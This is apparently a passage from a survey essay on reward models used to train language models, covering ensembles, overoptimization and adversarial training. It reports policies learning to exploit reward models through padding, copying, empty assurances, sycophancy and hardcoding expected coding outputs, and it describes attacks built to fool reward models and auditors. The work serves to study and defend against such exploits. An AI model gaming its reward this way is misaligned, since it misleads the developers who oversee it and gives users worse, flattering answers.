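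Part of the problem is that the models judged how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. When two proposals were written for the same question, 42% of the models' stated justifications were based on that question, compared with 5% when the proposals were written for different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs. A policy trained against such a judge could earn reward by echoing the wording of the request, regardless of the plan's scientific value.

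Fable 5 improved with more thinking, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. It was the only model to improve with effort both when comparing proposals and when scoring them one at a time. Showing the models examples of experts' choices had mixed effects. Some models used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked, then chose proposals based on those preferences.

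The experts' disagreements show how hard it is to define the right answer. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, which a second reading can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable, such as how to weigh importance against tractability. More careful reading won't settle these last two kinds of disagreement, and a value model trained on the average opinion would hide them without resolving them.

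A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that the models could not search the web. Ten minutes is a short time to judge a project that might take months, which weakens the claim that the labels identify the better proposal. But the objection doesn't explain why the models did so much worse than people working under the same time pressure.

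### Why high accuracy on citations doesn't carry over

A language model can predict citations with more than 80% accuracy and still do no better than guessing on safety proposals, because the proposals differ much less in ambition, polish and topic than the papers compared in the citation test. Those papers have different authors and range from major product announcements to narrow theorems, while one model wrote all the proposals using the same procedure and format.

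Safety labels are also a less certain target than citation counts. A citation count sums the choices of many readers over months or years, whereas each safety label is one person's opinion. Another expert disagrees with that opinion about a quarter of the time, so even a perfect model of expert taste could not match every label.

A judge can also learn from a completed paper's abstract that the idea worked, if it reports a large improvement. With a proposal, the judge has to predict whether the idea will work, and many of the disagreements among the experts were about that prediction.

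The reward models in *TIGER* reached 77% and 80% accuracy on the two PhD researchers' preferences, but the ideas being compared came from five language models of very different strength. A reward model could do well partly by recognizing a stronger model's writing, which doesn't help in training, where one policy writes all the ideas. Consistent with this, the reward model's selection seems to have added little when the ideas all came from the starting model. The trained policy beat that model's single ideas in 60 of 76 comparisons, and it did exactly as well against the ideas the reward model had picked as the best of eight.

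The main results of the citation study and the safety test have no models in common, so the two studies also differ in the systems they tested. Running Scientific Judge on the safety proposals would show directly whether anything it learned from citations helps it judge them.

### Letting experiments decide

Models look much stronger when they can learn from results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave language models eight research problems in AI development. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the outcome, and the model decided what to try next. Sherburn measured how much compute each model needed to match the score of the best human expert on the task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

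This is consistent with the poor results on safety proposals, because here a model could correct a bad guess after the next experiment, and its score depended on measured performance. The problem was also fixed in advance, so the test didn't cover the choice of what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

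*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models choose research directions. It gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the research communities in broad direction but fell far behind in concrete approach. Later publications would have a similar flaw to citations as a training signal, because an original idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

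Experiments could give a policy a much more reliable reward than a judge's opinion, at least in fields where a useful experiment takes only hours. But they measure progress on a question already chosen. A policy that chooses its own questions could pick those where progress is easiest to measure, and a learned value model or people would again have to judge whether those questions were worth asking.

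## Ensembles: combining several value models

Any single value model has errors that a policy could learn to exploit. One defense is to score each answer with several models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into one. If the models make different errors, an answer that one model overrates may still get an accurate score from the others.

### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt. The first answer is sound. The second is poor but contains something that one model badly overrates. The third is also poor, but all five models overrate it.

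| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.68 |
| Fools all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean works if the models' errors roughly cancel, but one extreme error can outweigh four correct scores, as in the second row. The median tolerates extreme errors as long as most models are right. The minimum works if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, but it also rejects good work that a single model underrates. Subtracting a multiple of the variance or standard deviation makes sense only if disagreement is a sign of error, and neither this nor any of the other rules helps with the third answer.

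The minimum and the median also require comparable scales. A reward model's scores have no natural zero, so one model might score every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others do. This doesn't change how the mean ranks the answers, but the minimum then nearly always comes from that model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) solves this by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero.

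### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each of $n$ models has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the mean's error is then

$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\times 0.5 = 0.5 + \frac{0.5}{n}.$$

Suppose each value model's error is the sum of a part shared by all the models and an individual part, both with variance 0.5. Averaging the models shrinks only the individual part, so the variance of the average error falls from 1 with one model to 0.75 with two, 0.6 with five and 0.525 with twenty, but never below 0.5. If the models' errors were independent, averaging five models would reduce the variance to 0.2.

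A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Two studies measured correlations on panels used only for evaluation. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among judges from seven model families, and *SynthAVE* (2026) found 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

Optimization makes the models' shared errors matter more. A trick that earns 5 undeserved points from only one of five models raises the mean score by 1 point, while a trick that works on all five raises it by 5, so training reinforces the shared trick more strongly. If errors are normally distributed and the five-model ensemble overrates an answer by 3 points, shared error accounts for 2.5 of those points on average.

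Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much extra optimization an ensemble allows. Let $v$ be the variance of the mean's error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Apart from any error that affects all answers to a prompt equally, the expected error of the highest-scoring answer among $K$ is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

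With a single model ($v = 1$), this limit is about 3.0 for 100 answers. Five models with $v = 0.6$ reach the same limit at about 2,150 answers, and an infinitely large ensemble reaches it at 10,000. An ensemble therefore lets a developer optimize harder at the same risk, but the gain is bounded no matter how many models are added.

### Two studies from 2023 and their different conclusions

Thomas Coste and colleagues at Cambridge and University College London reported the more optimistic result in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They copied the 2022 design, with a 7-billion-parameter reference model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble contained five reward models with the same pretraining, trained on the same comparisons. The models differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. The main reward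 models had 44 million parameters. The team trained them with clean labels and then with 25% of the labels flipped, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final reference scores were up to 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to 75% higher with noisy ones. Ensembles that used the minimum or the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but those that used the mean did when the labels were noisy.

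Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, using the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing variance among its scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty prevented it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, preventing it took a KL penalty 20 times as large, which considerably lowered the final reference score.

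Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a more cautious conclusion. They trained reward models on human preferences for two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. For a third task, writing factually accurate news summaries, they trained the reward models on labels showing whether one text supports another.

To test whether pretraining matters, the team pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial weights and the sample of training text. The team then fine-tuned each version five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combined five models with different pretraining, while a finetune ensemble combined five fine-tuned copies of the same pretrained model.

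All 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. Yet on the Reddit and assistant tasks, two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. This diversity helped the ensembles. Under best-of-n on the Reddit task, answers chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter model beat the unoptimized policy's answers 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble.

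These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which could share the ensembles' errors. The team therefore also judged the outputs with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences. Ensembles still beat single models in PaLM 2's ratings, but those ratings showed more overoptimization under reinforcement learning than the first evaluator's had.

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the answers and found five exploits that pretrain ensembles did not prevent:

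- The assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. In the human data, only about 8% of the answers were lists, and annotators preferred them no more often than they rejected them.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- Reddit summaries also copied much more from the original post. Annotators had slightly favored both longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences.
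- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers. A short, vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

The team's explanation is that reward models disagree mainly about borderline answers like those in their training data. A policy can move far from those answers, where all the models in the ensemble extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In both, ensembles beat single models, and some overoptimization occurred under PPO. Differences in pretraining can't explain why the first study's conclusions were more optimistic, because it used only the less diverse kind of ensemble.

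The labels are a more likely reason. In a synthetic experiment, the reference model both supplies the labels and defines quality, so any quirk in its scores counts as quality. The remaining errors come from imperfect learning and randomly flipped labels, and may differ between ensemble members. Human annotators, however, have consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same bias.

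The choice of rule mattered less in the Google study. The mean was usually best or close to it, and more conservative rules did slightly better only for the smaller models on the Reddit task. This fits the arithmetic, because conservative rules guard against individual errors, which were probably larger in the tiny models with noisy labels. Afrin and Shihab also found no rule that clearly beat the mean when five reward models chose among 32 answers to arithmetic problems. But their test was small, and the model writing the answers was right only 3% of the time, so modest differences would have been hard to detect.

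### Four evaluators and the same collapse

The models in the 2023 ensembles all had the same architecture and came from the same team. Evaluators from different developers might share fewer errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested such a group while training a policy without labels. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved grade-school math problems, and an evaluator then received the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the evaluator's log probability of "Yes".

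The policy first served as its own evaluator. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a policy trained with the true answers. When training continued much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic, with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as before. The policy had learned templates to which most of the evaluators gave high rewards.

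This failure is more revealing because the ensemble averaged logarithms, which gives one firm "no" a large effect. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.31. A single evaluator that reliably rejected wrong solutions would therefore have greatly reduced their reward.

The collapse was easy to see because the problems had known answers. In an open-ended task, the developer would have seen only a smooth, rising reward. Telling a single evaluator the correct answers to just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, and doing so for 10% kept accuracy stable. This remedy cannot be used for essays and research ideas, which have no known correct answers.

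### What a larger ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove what happens as an ensemble grows. Their theorem treats the reward models $r_1, \dots, r_n$ as independent draws from one distribution, such as repeated runs of the same training procedure. Let $R_n$ be the mean of their scores, $\bar{r}$ the average score over all possible draws, and $r^*$ the true quality. All the scores and the true quality must be bounded. Finally, let $\pi(r,\lambda)$ be the policy that exactly maximizes score $r$ minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. Then, as $n$ grows,

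$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(R_n,\lambda)}[r^*] \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi(\bar{r},\lambda)}[r^*],$$

and the expected gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

If the models are right on average, so that $\bar{r} = r^*$, the ensemble's policy approaches the quality of a policy trained on true quality, but if they share a bias, it approaches the quality of one trained on the biased average. In the earlier arithmetic, that bias is the shared part of the error, which stays at 0.5 however many models are combined.

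The proof first shows that two scores lead to policies whose quality differs by at most a constant times the typical difference between the scores. Because $R_n$ is an average of independent draws, its typical difference from $\bar{r}$ shrinks at the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$, and so does the bound on the gap in policy quality. Halving that bound therefore takes four times as many models.

The constant can be enormous when the KL penalty is weak. For scores between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is about 7 at $\lambda = 1$ but about 5 billion at $\lambda = 0.1$. The theorem therefore shows what an ensemble approaches as it grows, but not whether five or even fifty models would be enough. It also assumes perfect optimization, which PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of in the paper's experiments. Those experiments did not include ensembles.

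Repeating the same training procedure can't remove a bias that the procedure creates. Developers have to change the procedure, for instance by using different pretraining or labels from different people. Combining reward models from several sources may not be enough, since *One Bias After Another* found persistent biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy in five strong reward models.

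### Cheaper versions

An ensemble of five models takes about five times as much computation to score an answer as a single model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the models' weights instead of their scores. It fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with different settings and data orders, then averages each weight across the copies to produce a single reward model. This works because copies with the same pretraining stay similar enough to average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model.

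On a summarization task, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, according to the paper's automated preference measure. Averaging also reduces the effect of wrong labels, because each copy memorizes them differently. Averaging more models delayed the eventual collapse in quality but did not prevent it. The method also requires shared pretraining, so it can't use the kind of diversity that helped most in the Google study.

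Another approach gives one language model several small scoring layers. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses three such layers on a 1.3-billion-parameter model and reports that this reduced overoptimization compared with standard PPO. The layers rely on almost the same underlying model, so they probably make many of the same errors.

*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts" and trains the enlarged network on preference pairs to produce a reward model with specialized experts. It then merges the experts back into a network of ordinary size, so scoring takes the same time as with an ordinary reward model, while the paper's four-model ensemble took 4.04 times as long. Training took about twice as long as for a single model, but half as long as for the ensemble. With the best setting, a policy trained on the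 merged model beat one trained on the ensemble's mean in 22.0% of comparisons, lost in 17.6%, and tied in the rest. Its reference score still declined after peaking, though less than with an ordinary reward model.

### Disagreement as an alarm

A developer can also monitor how much the members disagree. However, the members can make large errors even when they disagree little. The table is for five models, each with an error variance of 1, where disagreement is the average variance of their scores around the ensemble's mean.

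| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The two columns always add up to 1 because disagreement measures the part of the error that averaging removes. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't reveal the remaining error. If all five models give an answer an 8, the answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 and exploit a flaw that adds 5 points to every model's score. The developer needs evidence from outside the ensemble to tell which is true.

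Rising disagreement among an ensemble's members can be a sign that the policy is exploiting individual members. In Coste and colleagues' PPO runs with noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized their mean score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less and less about the policy's answers as training went on, particularly if the KL penalty was weak or the models had different pretraining. A developer who sees such a rise can pause training and have people judge the most disputed answers, or use those answers to look for new attacks.

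Disagreement between ensemble members is a less useful warning if the reward includes a penalty for it. With that penalty, the variance in the noisy-label runs grew by only about 20%. The penalty improved the reference scores in those runs, but a policy can also keep disagreement low by moving toward errors that all the members share. Models with different pretraining that are not used in the reward would give a more independent warning.

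## Adversarial training: finding exploits and retraining

Developers often discover an exploit only after the policy has learned it. In adversarial training, they look for exploits earlier by searching for answers that the value model scores too high. They label these answers as bad, retrain the value model on them, and search again.

The hard part of adversarial training is labeling the answers that a search finds. A search can easily find answers with high scores, but some of those answers deserve them. If a reward model gives a very high score to a story told entirely through shopping lists, the story may be a gimmick, or it may be excellent. Labeling an excellent story as bad would teach the model to penalize originality. Stories have no answer key, so methods of adversarial training differ mainly in what they use instead.

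### A second reward model as referee

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model likes and the second one dislikes. Both models' scores are first put on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores an answer $y$ above the starting policy's average for that prompt, the attacker's reward is

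$$r_{\text{target}}(y) - \lambda\, r_{\text{second}}(y),$$

where the team tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$. An answer that the target scores below that average always earns less, so the attacker gains nothing from answers that both models dislike. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10. An answer that scores 3 with the target and 1 with the second model earns −7, while one that scores 1 and −2 earns 21. The attacker thus looks for answers that the second model strongly rejects and the target still considers better than average.

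The team first tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reference model, following the 2022 design. An attack counted as a success only if the target scored the answer above average and the reference scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and on all test prompts. With equal weights on the two reward models, success on the training prompts fell to 16%. Ordinary overoptimization, run for three times as many steps as the best policy took, produced such failures on less than 3% of prompts.

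When it has no reference model, Adv-RM counts an answer as a true failure if the target scores it above average and the two reward models disagree about it far more than they do about ordinary answers. The lab results partly justify this rule. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the reference score for the starting policy's answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 for the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore a good indicator of a bad answer only when it is extreme.

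Human annotators confirmed most of the failures that Adv-RM found in three leading reward models. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of answers per method and confirmed 100% of the attacks on the 27-billion-parameter model, 83% on the 70-billion-parameter model and 79% on the 340-billion-parameter model. The adversarial answers repeated the prompt, contained nonsense in the middle of a long text, or lacked punctuation. Llama 405B, acting as a judge, confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. That reward model is also based on Llama, so the judge may share its weakness.

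The team then paired each failure, as the rejected answer, with one of the starting policy's better answers to the same prompt, as the preferred answer. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more pairs made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

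Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving, as judged by language models, for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. But in the synthetic test, their best reference score was only slightly higher. As with rubric dropout, the main benefit is that training can run longer before quality declines. The procedure also tripled the compute required. Accuracy on RewardBench, a fixed test, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the improvement would have been hard to see from that test.

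Adv-RM, like an ensemble that monitors disagreement, misses errors that its reward models share. If both reward models overrate flattery, the attacker isn't rewarded for producing it.

### Edits that should never raise a score

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, start from answers whose labels are already known. A rejected answer should not overtake the preferred one because someone swapped a few letters, and a good answer should not score higher with an unrelated sentence inserted. The team added a penalty to training for edits that raise the score. If $y'$ is the edited version of answer $y$, the penalty is

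$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; r(y') - r(y)\big)^2.$$

An edit that raises the score by 0.5 adds a penalty of $0.25w$, and one that lowers it adds no penalty. The weight $w$ sets the strength of this part of the training.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained at medium strength. For the three kinds of edits and swaps, the attacker tested 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps.

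| Reward model trained on | Letter and word edits | Word swaps guided by the model's gradients | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Letter and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

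Training against one attack gave only partial protection against others. Even the combined training hardly reduced the success of plausible word swaps, although it raised the average number of steps the attacker needed from 49 to 83. The study also covered models that rank search results, and for one type, sentence insertions succeeded more often when training on letter edits was stronger. With a smaller search budget, all of these models would have looked misleadingly safe.

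The team then used 8-billion-parameter reward models to train policies, and Gemini 3 Flash compared the results. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the policy from medium-strength combined training won 46% of comparisons against the policy from an ordinary reward model and lost 43%. With the stronger penalty, it won 46% and lost 40%. Both differences were statistically significant.

Medium and high strength did not differ significantly, and each had a slight lead under one of the penalties. The high-strength reward model trained better policies than the ordinary one even though it predicted held-out preferences less accurately, so a developer choosing between them by predictive accuracy would have picked the ordinary one. A single language model, Gemini, judged all the comparisons, so the results could miss exploits that also fool it.

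These edits are also cruder than what a trained policy usually does. Their labels are certain because nobody thinks a typo improves an essay. A flattering paragraph or an extra example might improve it, so labels can't be assumed in the same way for the exploits that matter most in open-ended work.

### An auditor that reads the reward model's activations

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, look for signs of exploitation inside the reward model. Just before scoring an answer, the model represents it as a long list of numbers, called activations. Two answers can have the same score but very different activations. A small network, the auditor, takes the activations as input and estimates the probability that the answer is genuinely good.

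The auditor trains against an attacker, a policy that earns reward both for high scores and for evading detection. Not every high-scoring answer by the attacker is an exploit, so the team needed a rule for choosing the bad examples. The rule compares the attacker's answer with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt:

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ measures how far the attacker's answer outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ measures how closely the change in activations from the rejected answer to the attacker's answer matches the direction of the change from the rejected answer to the preferred one. If the rejected, preferred and attacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, $G$ is 2. With $C$ = 0.9, $S$ is 0.2, because the attacker's answer seems better in the usual way. With $C$ = 0.1, $S$ is 1.8, and the answer looks suspicious.

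During policy training, the reward is the original score multiplied by $A^\gamma$, where $A$ is the auditor's estimate and $\gamma$ is usually 2. An answer with $A$ = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score, while one with $A$ = 0.2 keeps 4%. This works only if scores are positive, since multiplying a negative score by 0.04 would raise it.

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The sycophancy test measures whether a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees. Gaming means cheating on coding tasks, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

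| Training | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Coding tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| PPO with an ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| PPO with an ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| PPO with a reward model retrained on the attacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| PPO with the auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

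The result for Adv-RM is consistent with its tendency to miss errors that its reward models share. Retraining on the new attacker's answers worked better. Using the auditor worked better still, and it scored only slightly lower on helpfulness than ordinary PPO (78.6 against 79.2).

Beigi and colleagues attribute the last improvement to the auditor monitoring every answer during training, whereas a policy can eventually learn to exploit a retrained reward model. But the auditor's weights are also fixed while the policy trains, so in a long enough run the policy might learn to evade it too. The team expects the auditor to remain effective because it was trained against an attacker whose goal was to escape detection.

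Exploits carried over between tasks. An attacker trained only to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing rewarded flattery. One trained on sycophancy gamed 28.3% of coding tasks, up from 4.2%. Defenses carried over as well, but unevenly:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Average length (tokens) | Coding tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
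| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Coding | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Auditors trained on sycophancy recognized length exploits fairly well, and vice versa. Given one good answer and one exploit, they ranked the pair correctly about 76% of the time. Accuracy was only 55% to 62% when auditors trained on coding were tested on either of the other two tasks, or the reverse, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

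The drop in sycophancy under the coding auditor may therefore have little to do with detecting flattery. In a separate test, an auditor trained on randomly chosen bad examples ranked only 58% of pairs correctly, yet it still reduced sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.2%. Scaling down rewards almost at random seems to weaken optimization enough to reduce exploitation.

The auditor also depends on its examples of good answers, which the team validated with task-specific measures of true quality. Essays and research ideas have no such measures. If annotators consistently preferred flattering answers, flattery lies in the preferred direction, and the auditor has no basis for flagging it.

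### Removing a bias from the final layer

Retraining a reward model for every new exploit is slow. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) instead changes only the final layer, which turns the activations $h$ into the score $w \cdot h$.

They first collected 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a flawed one. For 784 of the pairs, on law, policy and compliance, two New York lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers. A language model then rewrote each good answer to introduce one flaw, such as a false appeal to authority or a missing caveat, while keeping its length and structure. Law students reviewed the results under the lawyers' supervision. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test of general questions. This is a costly but dependable way to label answers, because each bad answer was deliberately made worse than the good one and people have checked the legal ones.

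Eight public reward models chose the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but these averages hid severe weaknesses. For example, one 3-billion-parameter model chose correctly in only 21% of the pairs in which caveats had been removed from the flawed answer.

HARVE takes the pairs that fooled a model in its weakest categories and computes the average difference in activations between the flawed and the good answers. If $P$ projects onto the directions found in this way, the new final layer is

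$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w.$$

In a two-dimensional example, let $w = (3, 4)$ and let the exploit direction be $(1, 0)$. A flawed answer whose activations differ from the good one's by $(1, -0.5)$ scores 1 point higher. With $\alpha = 1$, the new layer is $(0, 4)$, and the flawed answer scores 2 points lower. The team chose an $\alpha$ between 1.1 and 2.5 for every model, which goes beyond removing the bias and makes the edited models penalize activations that the originals rewarded.

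The edit raised accuracy in the targeted categories by more than 20 percentage points on average, and the edited models scored over 13 points higher than the better of two fine-tuned versions. In the other categories, five models improved and three lost up to 1.9 points. Seven of the eight models also improved on a separate benchmark.

Nobody has yet trained a policy against an edited reward model. Training might quickly make the edit obsolete, because the policy could find other ways to raise the score. Reversing a bias could also create a new one. For example, a reward model edited to penalize confident wording might start to favor needless hedging.

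### Attacking a rubric before training

A rubric is easier to repair than a reward model because its criteria are written down. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests each rubric with deliberately bad answers. In one example, the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer is Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

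In each round, one language model writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion in the rubric despite a serious defect. A grader confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the defect is present and substantially lowers quality. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad answer now loses a point and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

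The team measured rubric quality by how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine sets of comparisons. Rubrics written directly from the question scored 70.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing out bad answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible defects. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the gain came from better criteria.

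The repairs can add the kind of check that the medical rubrics lacked, but each one closes only one gap. The labels come from a language model acting as the quality judge, and if it mislabels a sound answer as defective, the repair can add a criterion that penalizes good work.

Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures across three small models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their advantage held after corrections for length and style, which is indirect evidence of less exploitation. The team did not track a reference score during training to see whether quality eventually fell.

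### Checking the claim most likely to be wrong

Checking even one claim against an outside source can determine a label that judges could only guess. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to choose which claim to check. After the policy writes a biography, the critic picks one claim that is probably wrong, and a validator compares it with Wikipedia. The policy earns 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the critic earns the opposite.

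Let $R_c$ be 1 if an answer meets requirement $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The answer meets all its requirements exactly when

$$\min_c R_c = 1.$$

If an answer failed any requirement, a perfect critic would always pick one it failed, so checking that one would replace checking them all. A real critic sometimes misses a failure, but the policy can't predict which requirement the critic will pick.

On eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. An ordinary reward model reached only 72.3%.

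Tests with a 4-billion-parameter model show what the method depends on:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Critic trained along with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training with random verdicts achieved nothing. Training with the frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the policy wrote fewer facts. Saying less made errors easier to avoid, as it did in the news summaries that left out numbers.

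The method suits tasks where the critic's objections can be checked objectively. A validator can run a program on an unusual input, look up whether a cited paper exists, compare a drug dose with a guideline or click a button that supposedly doesn't work. In a story, it could confirm that a character who died in chapter two speaks in chapter five. But no outside check can settle whether the dialogue is wooden, an essay is persuasive or a research question is worth years of work. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but the validator for objections like these would be another judge, which the policy could learn to exploit.

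Even where the check works, it covers only part of quality. A biography can be entirely accurate and still be dull or omit what the person is known for.

### Critics that change with the policy

The frozen critic in *RLAC* also became less useful as the policy was trained to write code. Over three rounds, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the share for a critic that kept learning stayed above 39%. This supports the Qwen team's argument that evaluators have to keep improving as the policy improves.

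Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, found a similar effect with a critic that gives advice. The policy attempts a task, the critic writes eight diagnoses of what went wrong, and the policy tries again with each one. If the score rises from $s_o$ to $s_r$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the critic earns

$$\ln\frac{1.1 - s_o}{1.1 - s_r}.$$

An improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29, while one from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05. The critic is therefore still rewarded for finding small flaws once the policy is good.

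With a 4-billion-parameter policy, freezing the critic lowered the final score on all four sets of tasks, which included online shopping and simulated science experiments. On two of them, the policy did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic, possibly because it followed advice that no longer fitted its mistakes. A program can compute the scores for these tasks. The policy and the critic both learn from those scores, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that any error in them would mislead both models.

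According to the Chinese company Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its language model Kimi K2, the model compares its own answers to open-ended prompts using rubrics, and the results serve as rewards. Developers keep updating the model's judgment with fresh answers to problems whose solutions a program can verify, which gives it a steady supply of correct labels on the current policy's work. It is less certain whether skill at judging code or math makes the model a better judge of essays, since the auditors' detection carried over poorly between coding and flattery.

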